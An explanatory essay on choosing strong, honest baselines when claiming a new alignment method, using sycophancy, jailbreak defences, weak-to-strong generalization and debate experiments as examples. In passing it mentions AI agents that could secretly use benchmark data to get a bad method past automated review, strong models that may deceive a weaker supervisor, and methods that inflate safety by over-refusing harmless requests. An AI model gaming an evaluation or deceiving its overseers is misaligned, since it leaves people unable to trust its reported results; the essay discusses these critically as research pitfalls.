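# Choosing the strongest honest baseline when claiming a new alignment method

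## What is a baseline, and what does a comparison with one show?

An alignment method is any procedure meant to make an AI model behave as its developers or users intend. Researchers who propose one usually report how often the model misbehaved with the method in place. To interpret that number, a reader also needs to know how the model would have done on the same test without the method, or with another method in its place. A baseline is a method that researchers compare with the new one to show what they could have had without it, and it may be as simple as leaving the model alone. A paper's headline result is the finding on which its main claim rests, usually the one in the title or abstract. For a new method, that result is nearly always a difference from some baseline, so changing the baseline changes the result even if the method stays the same.

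One example is sycophancy, in which a language model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or honest criticism. Researchers measure it in several ways. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) defines the sycophancy rate as the share of correct first answers that the model changes to wrong ones after the user objects. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) added a wrong suggestion from the user to multiple-choice questions and counted how often the model avoided it.

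### The methods

Prompting means writing instructions into the text the model reads, for instance "answer without being sycophantic". It doesn't change the model's weights, and it takes almost no effort to try.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used examples built from public language tasks to teach models that whether a statement is true does not depend on the user's opinion of it.

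Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) outlines the older version, in which developers train a reward model on those judgements to score answers, then use reinforcement learning (often an algorithm called PPO) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the judged pairs directly.

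A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it runs, to detect a property such as harmful intent. Steering changes the model's behaviour by altering those activations during the run. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* combines the two. It trains a probe to find a direction *w* that tracks sycophancy, then shifts the activation *h* along *w* by an amount set by a strength parameter α. A large positive α should make the model more sycophantic and a negative one less.

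Unlearning is training or filtering meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as how to make a weapon. Researchers sometimes apply its techniques to other problems. Irpan and colleagues tried one, which trains only on the answers a model should not give, against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into meeting harmful requests).

### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose someone writes that method M cuts sycophantic answers from 40% to 12%. The 40% might come from different questions or a stricter grader than the 12%. Even if both rates were measured the same way, adding one line to the prompt might also have cut the rate to 12%.

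According to ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), an international guideline for drug trials, a control group shows "what would have happened to patients" without the test treatment, or with a different treatment known to work. These comparisons answer separate questions, since a drug can be better than no treatment and still be worse than one already available.

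In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested a way to reduce sycophancy. They had noticed that models are more sycophantic when users make assertions than when they ask questions, so they had the model turn "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" into "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" and then answer that. They compared this method with a control prompt that kept everything except the rewriting, to test whether the extra instructions alone could explain the result. They also compared it with a prompt that simply told the model not to be sycophantic.

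On a statistical scale where lower means less sycophantic, the control scored 1.13, the plain instruction 0.51 and the rewriting 0.16. (A version in which a separate model did the rewriting scored −0.55.) So rewriting improved on doing nothing by 0.97, but a user who would otherwise have typed the plain instruction gains only 0.35. Both figures are correct, but the smaller one is a better guide to what the idea adds.

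A companion experiment had the opposite result. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" lowered the score from 1.42 to 1.19, a small but reliable improvement. This would have been a positive finding if the only comparison had been with an untreated model, but the plain instruction lowered the score to 0.73. Dubois and colleagues concluded that the change of perspective was not an effective remedy.

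These were single-turn conversations built from 40 debatable questions, with one wording of the instruction. A plain instruction does not always have the same effect. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), where the user was one party to a dispute, the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed overwhelmingly sycophantic under every instruction the researchers tried. GPT-4.1 became biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic.

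### Five comparators and a ceiling

Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, hold that a new deep learning method needs to be compared with versions of itself that lack a component, with simpler methods, and with the best existing ones. It should also be compared with two more basic baselines, the model without the method applied and a rule that takes no skill.

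Nearly the whole set comes from experiments by Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their new method, activation consistency training (ACT), records the model's activations on a clean question, then trains the model to produce similar activations when a user's wrong suggestion is added to the question. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, with no suggestion from the user. The trivial rule is an addition to their results, and its scores are calculated.

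| Comparator | What a reader learns from it | Here | Avoided the wrong suggestion | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Does the method have any effect? | Untreated model | 48.9% | 61.0% |
| Trivial rule | Does a good score take any skill? | Never pick the user's option; otherwise guess | 100% | 25% |
| Simple method | Would something plainer do? | Fine-tuning on an older model's answers | 61.8% | 52.8% |
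| Best existing method | Is this an advance on what people already have? | DPO | 72.0% | 60.9% |
| Ablation | Does this part of the method contribute? | ACT on the later half of the layers only | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| *The new method* | | ACT | 64.0% | 58.6% |
| *Ceiling (not a baseline)* | How much room is left? | Activations copied from the clean question | 86% | not given |

Without the untreated model, nobody can rule out that the model would have behaved well anyway. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, avoided the wrong suggestion 86.7% of the time with ACT and 86.0% without it, and the error margins overlapped. It also matters which untreated model a paper uses. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, the treated models repeated the user's opinion up to 10% less often than models that had already had instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a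 model to follow requests. For one model in that work, instruction tuning had raised the figure by 26%, so a treated model could still be more sycophantic than it was before instruction tuning.

Comparing with the trivial rule helps catch scores that are easy to get for the wrong reason. The user in this test always suggests a wrong answer, so a rule that never picks the user's option scores 100%, even though it can only guess on ordinary four-option questions. Irpan and colleagues ranked methods by the harmonic mean of the two columns, which falls sharply when either is low. On that measure, the rule gets 0.40, the untreated model 0.543 and ACT 0.612.

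Such a rule would help in interpreting the results of *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026). Steering cut one model's sycophancy from 96.1% to 25.1%, and the three best models finished within a percentage point of one another. The paper proposes that steering brings different models into a similar internal state in which they defer less to authority. But the models would also score about the same if steering had reduced them to guessing, and the score of a guessing rule on the same questions would help to distinguish the two explanations. Beating a trivial rule is no great achievement in itself, and *The Dutch Draw* (2022), on baselines for yes-or-no prediction, warns that doing better than a simple dummy may carry no information.

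With a simple method in the table, a reader can ask how much of the improvement needed the new idea. One way to put a number on it is the share of the gain recovered:

share recovered = (simple method − doing nothing) / (new method − doing nothing)

Ellington and colleagues use the same ratio, with a trivial predictor as the zero point, to grade baselines written automatically by a language model. For Gemma 2 2B, ordinary fine-tuning recovers (61.8 − 48.9) / (64.0 − 48.9), or about 85% of ACT's gain. It also lowers MMLU accuracy by eight points, compared with about two for ACT. This smaller loss of general usefulness is a better argument for ACT here than its larger gain. Irpan and colleagues did not report a plain "don't be sycophantic" instruction in this comparison, so that one sentence might have produced much of the gain.

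The best existing method is the comparator most likely to undercut a claim of improvement, but it can be hard to tell which method that is. DPO beat ACT by eight points on Gemma 2 2B. On the larger Gemma 2 27B, ACT reached 82.4% and DPO only 71.9%, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash DPO fell to 73.0%, well below the unmodified model. A team that could afford to test only one model could have accurately reported either a clear win or a clear loss for ACT, depending on which model it chose.

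An ablation is a run of the new method with one part removed, to test whether that part contributes. When Irpan and colleagues restricted ACT to the later half of the model's layers, avoidance dropped from 64.0% to 60.0% and the combined score from 0.612 to 0.600, so the earlier layers contribute. But every ablation is still a version of the new method. A researcher could remove each part of ACT in turn, find that each removal hurts, and never discover that DPO, which contains none of those parts, does better than the full method.

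The 86% in the bottom row comes from copying the clean question's activations into the run on the question with the suggestion. This requires a clean copy of every question, which Irpan and colleagues call impractical for arbitrary harmful prompts. A result that uses something unavailable in the intended setting, such as correct labels, is a ceiling. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, puts the ceiling at the top of a ladder of baselines. It is better to keep it separate, because falling short of it does not show that a method is worse than one people could deploy. The ceiling does provide a scale for judging improvement. ACT covered about two fifths of the distance between the untreated model and the ceiling.

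### Validation and test sets

Most methods have settings, such as the strength α in steering or the learning rate in fine-tuning. Researchers try several values and choose one using a set of questions called the validation set. They then run the chosen setting once on a separate set, the test set, to get the number they report. If they use the same questions for both steps, the reported number will be too good, because the chosen setting did best partly by luck on those questions.

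In their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for every method, picked the best run on two benchmarks, and reported results on four others. Without this separation, it is easy to end up tuning on the test data. Bista points out that a researcher who keeps adjusting a method after looking at test results has turned the test set into a validation set. Baselines need the same separation. If someone tries ten wordings of "don't be sycophantic" and picks the best one on the test questions, the instruction will look more effective than it is.

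### Working, working better and being new

To show that a method works, researchers compare it with an untreated model and use a trivial rule to check that the measure means something. A claim that it works better also needs a named rival, a measure and a setting. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) lists "our method outperforms all baselines" among the pitfalls of experimental design, since "outperforms" can mean almost anything until the researcher specifies where, how and why. Researchers also have to decide what limits the rival must respect and how much effort it deserves.

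Whether a method is new depends on earlier work, so only a literature search can establish it, and a new method can score well or badly. But novelty changes how people read a result. If a paper reports that a new method reduces sycophancy, most readers will assume that the new ingredient caused the reduction and that existing methods could not have achieved it. An ablation can test the first assumption, but testing the second requires a comparison with existing methods.

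ACT shows that a method can be new and work without being better than an existing one. It clearly worked on the four open models. The most similar existing method was bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, which trains a model to keep the answer it gave to the clean question when the user's suggestion is added. Irpan and colleagues had expected ACT either to prove untrainable or to win easily. Instead the two were about equal on sycophancy across the models, with BCT ahead on Gemini 2.5 Flash at 89.2% to 86.7%. On one jailbreak benchmark, BCT cut the attack success rate on that model from 67.8% to 2.9%, while ACT cut it only to 52.2%, though ACT left the model more likely to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. The paper reports all of this openly. Which method came first doesn't matter to a developer who only wants fewer sycophantic answers, and Irpan and colleagues thought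 BCT would probably be easier to put into production.

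## What makes a baseline both strong and honest?

The strongest honest baseline is the best-performing method, existing or obvious, that keeps to the same limits as the new method in the setting where people would use it. The definition includes obvious methods because the simplest alternatives are often unpublished. A developer can try telling the model not to flatter people, for example, without a paper proposing it.

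*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow, but its standard for a fair comparison also applies to alignment. The comparison should neither overestimate nor underestimate either method. The new method will look too good if the baseline performs below its potential, and too bad if the baseline uses something the setting rules out.

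### Limits that both methods must respect

A method may use only the information that people will have when they apply it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. When the gap between the two models was large, the strong model began to copy the weak one's mistakes well before finishing its first pass through the training data, so stopping early helped. When the team chose the stopping point using correct labels, the strong models achieved 15 percentage points more of the possible improvement on language tasks than at the end of training. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and don't accept it as a method, because nobody has the correct labels in the situation they care about.

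A baseline can have the same kind of unfair advantage. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models judged answers to questions about a story they could not see. A judge with the full story got 92.5% right, but a method for judging without the story shouldn't have to beat that.

The right baseline also depends on what access people have to the model. A developer who holds the model's weights can use steering, but a company that rents a model and sees only its text cannot. A steering paper for developers leaves out a serious rival if it tests only prompts, since the same developers could fine-tune. A paper on a prompting trick for rented models doesn't need to compare it with fine-tuning. Smaller differences in access can also matter. Khan and colleagues generated up to 16 versions of each argument and picked the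 most persuasive using log probabilities, a model's numerical confidence in each possible next word. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, could not get these numbers from their model, so they asked it to choose among four versions, and the extra versions did not help. A baseline that relies on asking the model to choose might understate what selection can do.

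A method that calls a model ten times may beat a baseline only because it had ten tries. Eimer and colleagues recommend comparing automated tuning methods with random search given two, four or ten times the usual resources. For language models, the equivalent is to sample several answers and take a majority vote. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Huang and colleagues that debate between copies of a model is no better than majority voting on reasoning problems when both use the same number of responses.

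Sometimes the baseline has the larger budget. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that reproduces machine-learning papers. Using the model GLM-5, the system scored 33.73 at $12.20 per task, while one baseline scored 22.37 at $54.90. The larger budget could have explained a win for the baseline, but since the baseline lost, the imbalance strengthens the result.

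Training data can favour either method. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), on AI agents that develop alignment methods, names secret use of benchmark data as one way a bad method could get past automated review. More often, the baseline has worse data. In the experiments by Irpan and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning used an older model's answers, which may partly explain why it did worse on MMLU. A baseline has an advantage if its model saw the test questions during training. Khan and colleagues checked for this by giving the judge the questions without the story or any arguments. It scored 48% on questions with two options, so it had evidently not memorised the answers.

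A threat model states who might attack or subvert a system and what they can do. Suppose a lab plans to publish a model's weights and wants to remove dangerous knowledge first. A filter on the model's outputs is not an honest baseline for unlearning, because anyone who downloads the model can delete the filter. It would be an honest baseline if the lab kept the model on its own servers. A comparison can also give the new method easier conditions, for instance if its inventors test it on last year's jailbreaks and compare the result with a published figure for a defence that was tested against attackers who had adapted to it.

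Capability loss, the reduction in general usefulness that a safety method causes, is the limitation that is easiest to leave out of a headline. Reporting that fine-tuning achieves 85% of ACT's gain, but not that fine-tuning lowers MMLU scores, would make the baseline look better than it is. A new method gets the same unfair advantage if it reduces harmful answers by refusing more requests of every kind and its paper reports only the drop in harmful answers.

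### Equal cost or equal result

McGreivy and Hakim describe a common mistake in their field. Researchers time a fast but rough machine-learning solver against a slow and very accurate conventional one. The conventional solver also runs faster, though less accurately, on a coarser grid. Ignoring this can lead to the finding that a method is "orders of magnitude faster than itself". They therefore require a comparison at equal accuracy or equal running time.

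Many safety methods have a similar setting that trades usefulness for safety. The figures below are invented. They compare a new training method with a filter that blocks any request scoring above some threshold.

| | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 40% | 2% |
| Filter, loose threshold | 20% | 4% |
| Filter, medium threshold | 10% | 8% |
| Filter, strict threshold | 6% | 12% |
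| New training method | 10% | 12% |

The new method gives half as many harmful answers as the loose filter. But the strict filter refuses the same share of harmless requests as the new method, 12%, and lets through only 6% of harmful ones. The medium filter is as safe as the new method and refuses only 8% of harmless requests. The filter is therefore better at equal usefulness and at equal safety, and the new method looked better only because it was compared with the loose threshold. Moving the filter's threshold from loose to strict cuts harmful answers by more than two thirds, so comparing harmful answers alone can show a large gain even when the method hasn't changed.

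Random refusal is a useful comparison. If the untreated model refused a random tenth of all requests, harmful answers would fall from 40% to 36% and refusals of harmless requests would rise from 2% to about 12%. A method with those two scores is no better than random refusal at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

Sometimes each method does better on a different measure. For example, BCT stopped more jailbreaks, while ACT answered more harmless requests that look dangerous. Researchers can't rank the two methods from such results until they either adjust one to match the other's refusal rate or decide how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one jailbreak.

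### A candidate list for one task

Suppose a company uses a small open model to answer customers' questions, and the model ends up agreeing when a customer insists on something false. A researcher has a new training method for this problem. The alternatives run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Candidate | What it would be here | What could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The current assistant | Nothing |
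| Write a better instruction | "Check the customer's claim before you agree", in several wordings | No control over the prompt |
| Filter inputs or outputs | A second model removes the customer's opinion from the question, or flags answers that changed without new evidence | Delay, and the price of a second call |
| Sample several answers and keep the best | Five answers and a majority vote | Five times the running cost |
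| Fine-tune on examples | Conversations in which the assistant politely holds to a correct answer | No access to weights, or no correct answers to train on |
| Use the best published method | DPO or BCT | Missing data or code |
| Switch to a newer model | The same assistant on another model | Price, privacy, or a need to run the model in-house |

The researcher rules out any candidate that breaks a limit, explains why, and compares the new method with the best remaining candidate. Some candidates will fail for reasons specific to the task. For example, majority voting helps when a model is wrong some of the time, but not when it gives way every time, because all five answers will be wrong. The list should also include combinations of methods, since a company can both fine-tune a model and improve its instructions.

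It is easy to forget that switching models can be an alternative to a new method, because a paper normally uses one model throughout. Chen and colleagues handled this well by comparing their system with "matched" baselines, which used the same underlying model, and separately with OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5. With Gemini 3 Flash, their system beat the best matched baseline by 9.92 points but Codex by only 1.07. It cost $15.67 per task, against $33.05 for Codex, so its lower price matters more than its higher score to someone free to choose any model.

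How much a newer model would help depends on the safety test. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this for the models of the time. They took 26 chat models and reduced each one's scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as MMLU, to a single capability score. To do this they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differ most. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A positive correlation means that more capable models tended to score as safer.

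| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Not discriminating in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
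| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. This allows what they call safetywashing, in which a developer presents an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety.

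On TruthfulQA, then, a newer model was a strong baseline for any special method. Switching to one would probably have made sycophancy worse in 2024, but that may no longer be true. In the 2025 experiments by Irpan and colleagues, an untreated Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the user's wrong suggestion far more often than the much smaller Gemma 2 2B did even with ACT. One pair of models can't overturn a correlation across 26 models, but it is reason enough to test a current model before assuming the old pattern persists.

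A metric that correlates strongly with accuracy can still be useful for some comparisons. The Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, but Ren and colleagues accept that it may work well for comparing methods on one fixed model. They doubt that researchers would keep to a rule that fixes the model, because people under pressure to improve a popular score tend to drop such rules.

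### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

All of this assumes that someone can tell good answers from bad ones. In scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, the supervisors lack correct labels. Experimenters have them only because they test on questions with known answers.

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a small model to stand in for the human supervisor. They first trained it on correct labels and recorded its accuracy, the weak performance. The small model then labelled new examples, and a large model trained on those labels, mistakes included, to give the weak-to-strong performance. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to get the strong ceiling. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), combines the three:

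PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. The formula resembles the share of the gain recovered, but it compares the student with a ceiling rather than a rival method. A PGR of 0.5 therefore doesn't show whether the method was worth inventing, because plain training on the weak labels usually gives a positive PGR too. Across 22 language tasks, with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, plain training recovered about 25% of the gap. A version that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions recovered nearly 80%, adding about 55 percentage points. Plain training recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred.

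Burns and colleagues also tried putting a few weakly labeled examples in the large model's prompt, which takes little compute. On seven language tasks, this matched or beat plain training for the largest models, though the confidence method still did better.

PGR values from different pairs of models are hard to compare. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened, whereas larger students recovered more on the language tasks of Burns and colleagues. A small gap between supervisor and ceiling also amplifies noise. If the gap is two points, one point of noise in the student's score moves PGR by 0.5.

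Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents then worked for five more days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The figures are comparable because they come from the same pair of models, although the effort was clearly unequal. A larger concern is that the agents had access to an evaluation server, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, and no server can calculate PGR without correct labels. Burns and colleagues also checked against correct labels many times, but they kept their largest model and about half the language tasks out of that process. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's gains did not carry over to a production model.

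### Debate, consultancy and the judge alone

Debate is another approach to scalable oversight. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers have usually compared it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

Khan and colleagues gave the story to the debaters and advisers but not to the judge. They limited every transcript to 900 words so that debate could not gain an advantage from more text.

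| | Language-model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| *Ceiling: judge has the story* | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

Debate and consultancy both did better than the judge alone. Consultancy achieved about a fifth of debate's gain with language-model judges and nearly two thirds with human judges. But these judges didn't have the text, so almost any quotation from it would help them.

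Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine tasks, most of which involved no information hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only where the judge couldn't see the source text. On mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage, and the weakest judge did better alone. If consultancy had been the only baseline, debate would have looked successful on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues say that consultancy is probably "a weak baseline to beat".

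The arithmetic shows why. Suppose the judge believes a truthful adviser with probability *a* and a lying one with probability *b*. As the adviser lies half the time,

accuracy = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, accuracy is 60%, so a judge who would have scored 70% alone does worse after taking advice. Human judges' accuracy also fell with consultancy in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), from 61.4% to 60.0% on claims about COVID-19, while it rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate. Accuracy after debate was ten points higher than after consultancy, but only seven points higher than the debate judges' initial accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also argues for measuring what judges believe beforehand. In one of its comparisons, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.85% to 90.40% after debate,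 while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) uses the same values of *a* and *b* and rejects judge accuracy as the measure. On this view, training needs telling the truth to earn more than lying. Here the truth earns 0.8 and lying earns 0.6, even though the judge is right only 60% of the time.

*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes a stronger baseline, in which developers train the adviser to be as convincing as possible and let it choose which answer to defend. If true answers are easier to defend, even an adviser with bad intentions will learn to give them. A debate researcher objected that a lone adviser can make a plausible case both that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and that a judge may notice the flaw only when comparing the two arguments.

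Kenton and colleagues tested a version without the training. When the strong model chose which side to argue, judges were about as accurate with a single adviser as with a debate, and sometimes more accurate with the adviser. But when the model chose the wrong side, judges caught the mistake much more often in a debate. A developer who mainly fears confident errors from a strong model could still prefer debate.

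Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used open consultancy as their main baseline. In consultancy, a strong model solved coding or logic problems and defended its solution, and a weaker judge marked it right or wrong. Debate added a critic who was free to agree with the solution. The critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. On the coding problems, replacing the critic with a second adviser did not close the gap, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. But for one pair, a simpler instruction to the judge raised the consultancy score and cut debate's lead from 14.0 points to 7.3, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure. They also found that the critic's first statement produced all of the gain, so a single critique is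 an alternative to the full debate that takes less computation.

### When is a baseline unfair?

An author who calls a baseline unfair should be able to name the limit it breaks in the setting where people would use the new method. A good test case is the exchange under Roger's post, where a researcher who had used the assigned-side design defended it by pointing out that a judge can score 90% by always agreeing with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, without supervising anything. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the strong model chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, so always agreeing with it would have scored well there too.

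That defence holds for measuring how much a judge learns from each procedure, since both then need to start from the same 50% chance. It also justifies rejecting blind trust as a rival baseline if the threat model includes a strong model that may be deceiving its supervisor. It doesn't justify leaving out open consultancy when claiming that debate is a good way to get answers from an untrusted expert, because Roger designed open consultancy for that situation. Roger accepted assigned-side consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work.

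Other complaints about a baseline can be judged the same way. A newer model is a fair baseline if the claim is about what a company should deploy, but not if the claim is that a training method improves a given model. Prompting is a fair baseline for steering if the user can write the prompt and both methods aim at the same behaviour. A baseline is not unfair just because it is simple or comes from another field.

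## How does unequal effort create a gain that is not there?

A baseline can meet every limit in the comparison and still be weak because nobody spent much time on it. Suppose a team develops a steering method that makes a model less sycophantic. The method can be applied at any of ten layers and five strengths, so the team tries all 50 combinations and reports the best. For the baseline, they write one instruction, "don't flatter the user", and run it once. Even if steering and prompting work equally well, steering will usually score better in this comparison.

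### The best of many tries

Say that both methods average 70% across their possible settings, and that scores vary from one setting to the next with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Assume too that the scores follow a normal distribution and that the tries are independent. The best of *n* tries falls below some score *x* only if all *n* of them do. If a single try falls below *x* with probability F(*x*), then

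P(best of *n* ≤ *x*) = F(*x*)ⁿ

The best of 50 tries has an even chance of beating a score that a single try beats only 1.4% of the time. The expected best score is the average of the best score over all possible sets of 50 tries.

| Number of tries | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | In points, if the standard deviation is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
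| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.4 |

The team should therefore expect to report about 73.4% for steering and 70% for the instruction, a gain of 3.4 points even though the two methods are equally good. Trying five wordings of the instruction would have halved this gap, and trying ten would have cut it to 1.1 points, so the early tries matter most.

### Luck and real sensitivity

The meaning of those 3.4 points depends on why the scores vary. If all 50 settings are really equally good, the winner was just lucky with the test questions or with the random choices made during training. It should score about 70% on fresh questions, and the gain disappears.

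If some settings really are better than others, the chosen one will still score about 73.4% on fresh questions, and users will benefit. But this doesn't show that steering is better than prompting, because a similar search might have found an equally good instruction. Testing on fresh questions can reveal that a score was lucky, but not that one method was tuned more than the other.

In most experiments, the variance comes from both real differences and noise. If real differences account for half of it, about half of the 3.4 points should remain on a fresh test.

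In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores vary across settings and across random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. They studied methods that train robots and game-playing agents from recorded behaviour, usually trying about 200 settings for each method on each dataset and repeating some runs with different seeds. Scores varied more across settings than across seeds in 92% of the combinations of method and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal. In this field, then, finding a good setting depends mostly on tuning, but which of the good settings scores highest depends a lot on luck.

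### Choosing on the test set

When researchers choose settings on the test set, the gain they report includes some luck. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, found this mistake in their own software, Orcetra, which automatically tries out prediction models on tables of data. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of 513 datasets, against 21.6% and 10.9% for two established tools. But it had scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the highest score, while the other two tools chose their models using only the training data. Orcetra also took a median of 120 seconds despite a 60-second limit, while one of the other tools took 62.

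Zhang and Zhao corrected both problems and reran the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins on these fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its lead over each rival became too small to distinguish from chance. To find out how much of the drop came from choosing on test data, they scored the same searches in two ways on 104 datasets. Orcetra won 37.5% when it chose on test data and 32.7% when it chose on validation data, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the remaining drop to unequal computing time.

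Peeking raised Orcetra's accuracy by an average of only 0.27 points. A common approximation for the expected best of *K* tries, σ√(2 ln *K*) above the mean, predicted 1.30 points. This prediction was too high mainly because every candidate was scored on the same test examples. An easy set of examples raises all the scores together, which gives no candidate an advantage over the others. The derivation above has the same limitation, so its standard deviation should include only the variation that differs between tries.

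Even 0.27 points mattered here, because Orcetra's median lead in accuracy over its better rival was 0.10 points. The original result was also statistically significant, with a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁴⁵ against one rival. This did not rule out a false gain, because the test could show only that Orcetra won more often than chance would allow, and peeking favoured it on every dataset.

Podstawski (2026), in *Big Claims, Small Margins*, found a similar effect in methods that use language models to classify linked documents, such as papers that cite one another. The released code for one method chose the settings with the highest accuracy on the test data. Podstawski reconstructed that procedure for three simpler models and found that it raised their accuracy by 0.30 points on average and 0.91 at most.

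The effect could be larger in alignment research, which often uses small test sets. Zhang and Zhao's median test set for classification had 6,000 examples, which gives a typical accuracy score a standard error of about 0.56 points. A sycophancy rate near 50%, measured on 100 questions, has a standard error of 5 points. As a later section describes, sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features) lost an apparent advantage over simple probes once researchers chose between the two methods on validation data.

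### Other ways to favour one side

A team can copy a baseline's published score instead of running the baseline itself. This saves money and is reasonable when everything else matches, but it often doesn't. Podstawski found one paper in which all 32 baseline scores in one part of a table were identical to those in an earlier paper, and found no statement that they came from there. Two other papers reported 95.03% and 90.34% for the same method on the same split of the data, and their figures for another method were 12.5 points apart. The papers may have given the methods different inputs. A team whose new method scored 93% could have reported that it beat the first method or lost to it, depending on which figure the team copied.

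Another shortcut is to run the rival method with its default settings, which its inventors may have chosen for a different task. When Omi and colleagues tuned existing methods on 49 datasets, the methods did much better than with their published settings, and two swapped places in the ranking. Simple methods can lose the most when they aren't tuned. Behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy the recorded actions, often ranked near the bottom in earlier comparisons. After tuning, it was closer to the middle on robotics and similar control tasks, and a version that first filtered out the worse recordings came first on Atari games.

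Extra random seeds are harmless if researchers report the average, because averaging more runs makes a score more precise without raising its expected value. But if they report the best run, extra seeds raise the expected score. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between seeds, the best of 20 runs should beat a single run of an equally good method by about 2.8 points.

Researchers can also leave out the benchmarks on which their method lost. Suppose they test a new method and an equally good baseline on 12 benchmarks, and each score has an independent error of 1.5 points. The new method will score higher on about six of them by chance, by an average of about 1.7 points. If the paper reports only those six, the new method will appear better on every benchmark.

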